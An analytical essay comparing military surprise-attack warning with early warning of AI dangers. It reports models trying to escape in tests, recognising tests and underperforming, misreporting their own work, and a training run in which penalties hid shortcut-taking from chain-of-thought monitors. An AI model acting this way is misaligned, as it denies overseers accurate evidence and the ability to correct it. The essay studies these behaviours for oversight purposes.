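Military analysts usually look for a decision that somebody has made and is hiding. Langan Riekhof and Lin define strategic technological surprise as a development in technology that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. By this definition, a surprise does not require a hidden decision or anyone's intent. It may lie in the invention itself, its timing, an unforeseen use, the speed of its spread, or effects that appear decades later.

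Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to take over the British institute's small test network, is an example. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as a general-purpose Anthropic model that was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained it on such tasks. The skills came from its training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, so a spy who stole the training plan would not have found hacking among its goals.

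The lack of a plan makes tactical warning harder, because there is no attack order to intercept, but it may make strategic warning easier, because nobody has a reason to disguise the trend. The AI Security Institute had been testing models' hacking abilities since 2023, when the best could barely manage beginners' tasks, and it described Mythos as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* drew on about fifteen benchmarks and found a major advance in turning known flaws into working attacks. Someone who followed these tests could have expected a model like Mythos, but not the month it would arrive.

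Officials can still be surprised when evidence is public if they never see it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that it shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, who had seen China's progress in publications, patents and commercial activity. Policymakers seldom talked to these researchers. China watchers had also assumed that Chinese companies could not keep up without the advanced chips Washington barred them from buying. Chinese engineers instead tailored their software to the chips they had, a technique known for decades.

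Langan Riekhof and Lin are less convincing when they list China as the "perpetrator" of this surprise, alongside Japan at Pearl Harbor, because DeepSeek published its model for anyone to use. The failure was mostly in getting information to the people who needed it. Stanford University (2026) reports that Amy Zegart, who helps lead a new group on technological surprise there, wants to bring together "people who are watchers in different areas", which might have been enough to prevent this surprise.

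### Indicators without past disasters

Analysts know from many wars that armies move ammunition, fuel and field hospitals before they attack, and they can count how often armies do this and then go home. Nobody has yet lost control of an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so researchers can only guess how often models would deceive people in the month before one. They can count how often models deceive people in an ordinary month, but they need both numbers to calculate a likelihood ratio.

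The contrast with military warning is only partial, because the Cold War lists also covered a nuclear war that had never happened. But analysts at least knew how Soviet armies had prepared for earlier campaigns.

Indicators based on theory can also be met without anyone raising an alarm. Before today's language models existed, Bruce Pease, a former American intelligence analyst, proposed three milestones in an essay for The Cipher Brief: a machine would recognise a fact, notice that something expected was missing, and ask why things happen. Models now meet the second milestone whenever they point out a missing step in a proof.

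*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and the page describes the response as "a collective shrug". It also argues that the harm may not grow in proportion to the danger. For example, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's) would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

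Dismissing models' escape attempts in tests may have been a mistake, but it was not obviously one. Many of these tests used contrived scenarios, and a model with no dangerous goal might also try to escape because it was playing the role the test suggested. The more often harmless models try to escape, the weaker the evidence an attempt provides that a model is dangerous.

### Developers hold the evidence

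An enemy planning a surprise attack hides the best evidence of it, whereas AI developers themselves hold the best evidence of danger from their systems. They may lose money and their lead over rivals if they stop development. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence "even in their own minds".

Even an honest developer could wait too long to pause, because it would bear only part of the losses from a disaster. Suppose a needless pause costs a company 10 units, and a disaster would cost the world 1,000, of which the company would bear 50. If the company counts only its own losses, it should pause once the chance of a disaster passes about 17 percent, but counting the whole world's losses lowers that threshold to about 1 percent.

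Still, developers are much better sources than an enemy's general staff. Governments can compel them to hand over records, employees can speak out, and companies sometimes publish evidence against themselves, as OpenAI did after the July intrusion. But developers have a reason to exaggerate a model's dangers, because a dangerous model sounds impressive. Epoch AI compared the benchmarks for Mythos partly to check whether the claims about it were overblown.

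The closest historical comparison to an AI developer is Israeli military intelligence in 1973, which controlled both the best listening devices and the only official estimate. Ministers needed access to the underlying evidence to check that estimate, and governments need the same access to check a developer's estimate.

### An opponent that people can test

A developer can give a model the same task thousands of times, change one condition and run it again, whereas Israeli analysts could not repeat the events of October 1973 to see how often Egypt would attack. The nearest wartime equivalent to such a test is Rochefort's false report of a water shortage at Midway, a trick he could try only once or twice before the Japanese became suspicious.

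His trick also had a weakness that AI tests share. A Japanese message about the water would nearly settle the question, but silence would not. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that passing a test proves a model has an ability, but failing does not prove the model lacks it. In one test, an older OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, exploited 5 percent of software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

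Tests give early warning only if some milder ability appears well before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that both could appear between two rounds of testing, or at the same time. A powerful model could also cause harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally, before any test for release.

Some models also show signs of recognising tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the reasons reliable testing before release "has become harder to conduct" (quoted in Briefly, *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*).

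Repeating a test does not remove these problems. Suppose testers think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that each test would find it 80 percent of the time. If the tests were independent, five clean results would lower the chance to less than 0.01 percent. But suppose there is a 30 percent chance that every test would miss the ability if the model had it, because the testers have poor tools or the model holds back. Five clean results would then leave the chance at about 7 percent, and fifty more would hardly change it.

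Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do. They are right if the limit has to be certain, but a fall from 20 percent to 7 percent is still useful. Testing remains the main advantage that people watching AI have over people watching armies. It works best with varied tools and testers, since more of the same tests would miss the same things.

### Does deception have a counterpart?

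A model that recognised a test and deliberately did badly would be practising denial, much as an army does when it hides its tanks. But a model can also produce misleading evidence without planning to. *Why do models task game* notes that when models misreport their own work, their reasoning often contains no planned deception. A typical line is "Let me summarize what I've done", followed by a false summary. It is unclear how much of this misreporting is intended to deceive.

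Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, much as codebreakers read an enemy's telegrams. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how Google accidentally damaged this source of evidence. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as satisfying the grader without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

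Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, wording related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent. But the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, and signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26 percent. The training run was small, and no released model came from it.

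Suppose the model took shortcuts in 100 of 1,000 tasks at the start and 126 at the end. It would leave about 11 of them unmentioned at the start and 46 at the end. Someone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would think that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by a quarter. Among tasks where the reasoning mentioned no shortcut, the chance that the model had taken one would rise from about 1 percent to 5 percent.

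A government that discovers that its enemy is reading its telegrams may also stop mentioning its plans and carry on with them, but it does so on purpose. Training can remove words from a model's reasoning without the model intending to hide anything, because training reinforces whatever text avoids the penalty. Google also caused the silence itself by applying the penalty, whereas American codebreakers only read Tokyo's telegrams. An intelligence service cannot rerun a war to find out why the enemy went quiet, but Google could look for the cause by comparing the run with a similar one in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. In that run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

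The comparison with telegrams also makes written reasoning seem more reliable than it is. A general has to tell his units what to do, but a model's written reasoning need not include whatever produced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports that some models, when asked separately whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X, answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13 percent in one model but was only 0.04 percent in another, so the reasoning is often a good guide but not a complete one.

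Google gives its accident as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to preserve the reasoning as evidence. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports simple experiments in which penalising mentions of cheating in the final answer also removed them from the reasoning. A developer can also lose this evidence through a design choice. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra uses a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step thinking.

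*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so these findings don't mean that cheating is becoming more common. Google's result is a reason to check such improvements by examining the models' work, not only what they write about it.

### No rehearsed way to stop

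A government that believes a warning of war can call up its reserves under a practised plan, while one that believes a warning about AI has to work out what to do. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix flaws in their software before such a model became widely available. It also offered them $100 million worth of use. This was a substantial precaution, but Anthropic devised it for one model, and it did not bind other developers.

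Officials with no response ready have less reason to listen to a warning, because under the alarm rule a warning that nobody can use is not worth the risk of a false alarm. Restraint also protects those who choose it less reliably than mobilisation does, since a company that pauses alone may lose its lead, whereas an army that mobilises alone is safer against attack. Pease expected people to wish they could slow down but feel unable to because of competitors who cared less about the human cost.

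Rehearsed responses also have problems. Israel's plan in 1973 depended on 48 hours' notice, which it did not get. Officials may also choose a plan because it is ready, whether or not it fits. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the American invasion of Iraq, which some officials had wanted before the attacks of 11 September, though Iraq was largely unrelated to those attacks.

This difference is the easiest to remove, because governments could write and practise plans for AI now. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend rehearsing a separate plan for each kind of technological surprise. Chorev and Predd argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) that American leaders could foresee many of the trends behind the 2001 attacks, the Arab uprisings and the invasion of Ukraine, but did not plan for the hardest forms those trends might take.

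### Whether anyone could learn from the worst case

The United States was surprised at Pearl Harbor and won at Midway six months later, but an existential AI catastrophe would leave nobody able to apply its lessons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes such catastrophes from those that humanity could eventually recover from, even if they affected a tenth of the world's people.

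A country that improves its warning system enough to halve its rate of missed attacks may still be likely to miss at least one in a century. That is a great improvement if the country can recover from each attack, but a terrible result if it can't recover from even one.

Most AI incidents so far have been small enough to learn from, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers will learn enough. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace its probable causes, including a worn wire, because they understood every part of the spacecraft. AI developers, they argue, often just retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. That claim is too sweeping, since Google isolated its mistake by comparing two training runs and OpenAI traced how its agents reached Hugging Face, although finding out what a model did is easier than finding out why.

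No one could hope to learn from a full nuclear exchange, so officers had to learn from false alarms such as those of 1979 and 1980. Near misses may also be the only way to learn about the worst AI outcomes, which makes it especially harmful when a developer keeps one private.

### Which cases fit best

The slow emergence of a dangerous ability is more like the Soviet collapse than like Pearl Harbor. Analysts could see for years which way the Soviet economy was heading, but nobody had set a date for its collapse. In Iran, the CIA expected a crackdown if the Shah was in real danger, and was reassured when none came. A developer who expects milder abilities to appear before dangerous ones could make the same mistake.

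People watching AI should be better at noticing a change than people watching the Soviet Union were, because they can test an AI model, while nobody could measure the thresholds in Kuran's theory of revolution. They may be no better at foreseeing the consequences. Langan Riekhof and Lin think the greatest risk may be failing to anticipate unplanned uses and long-term disruption, rather than failing to forecast the technology.

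A planned attack is the better comparison when a person or group uses AI as a weapon. It would also fit an AI system that pursued a goal it hid from its developers. A long record of good behaviour would then be weak evidence that the system could be trusted, as it is for a double agent whose controllers are saving him for one important lie.

Rivalry between states comes closest to the classic problem of surprise attack. Chorev and Predd write that Beijing and Washington have both made leadership in AI a strategic imperative. A government that built a powerful system for its armed forces would have a plan, a possible date and good reasons to hide both, and it would not let its rivals test the system. In August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, years earlier than American intelligence had expected. DeepSeek was an easier case because much of the evidence was public.

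If a project were secret, analysts would again need spies, intercepts and a good understanding of the other side. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that exercises in which people play a rival fail when the players assume the rival thinks as they do. Americans who assumed that Chinese engineers needed the newest chips made this kind of mistake.

Rivalry also makes restraint harder to recognise. A country that had paused its most advanced work would publish less about it, but so would a country that had moved the work to a secret laboratory. If both were equally likely to publish less, the drop in publications would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and a rival could not use it to tell which had happened.
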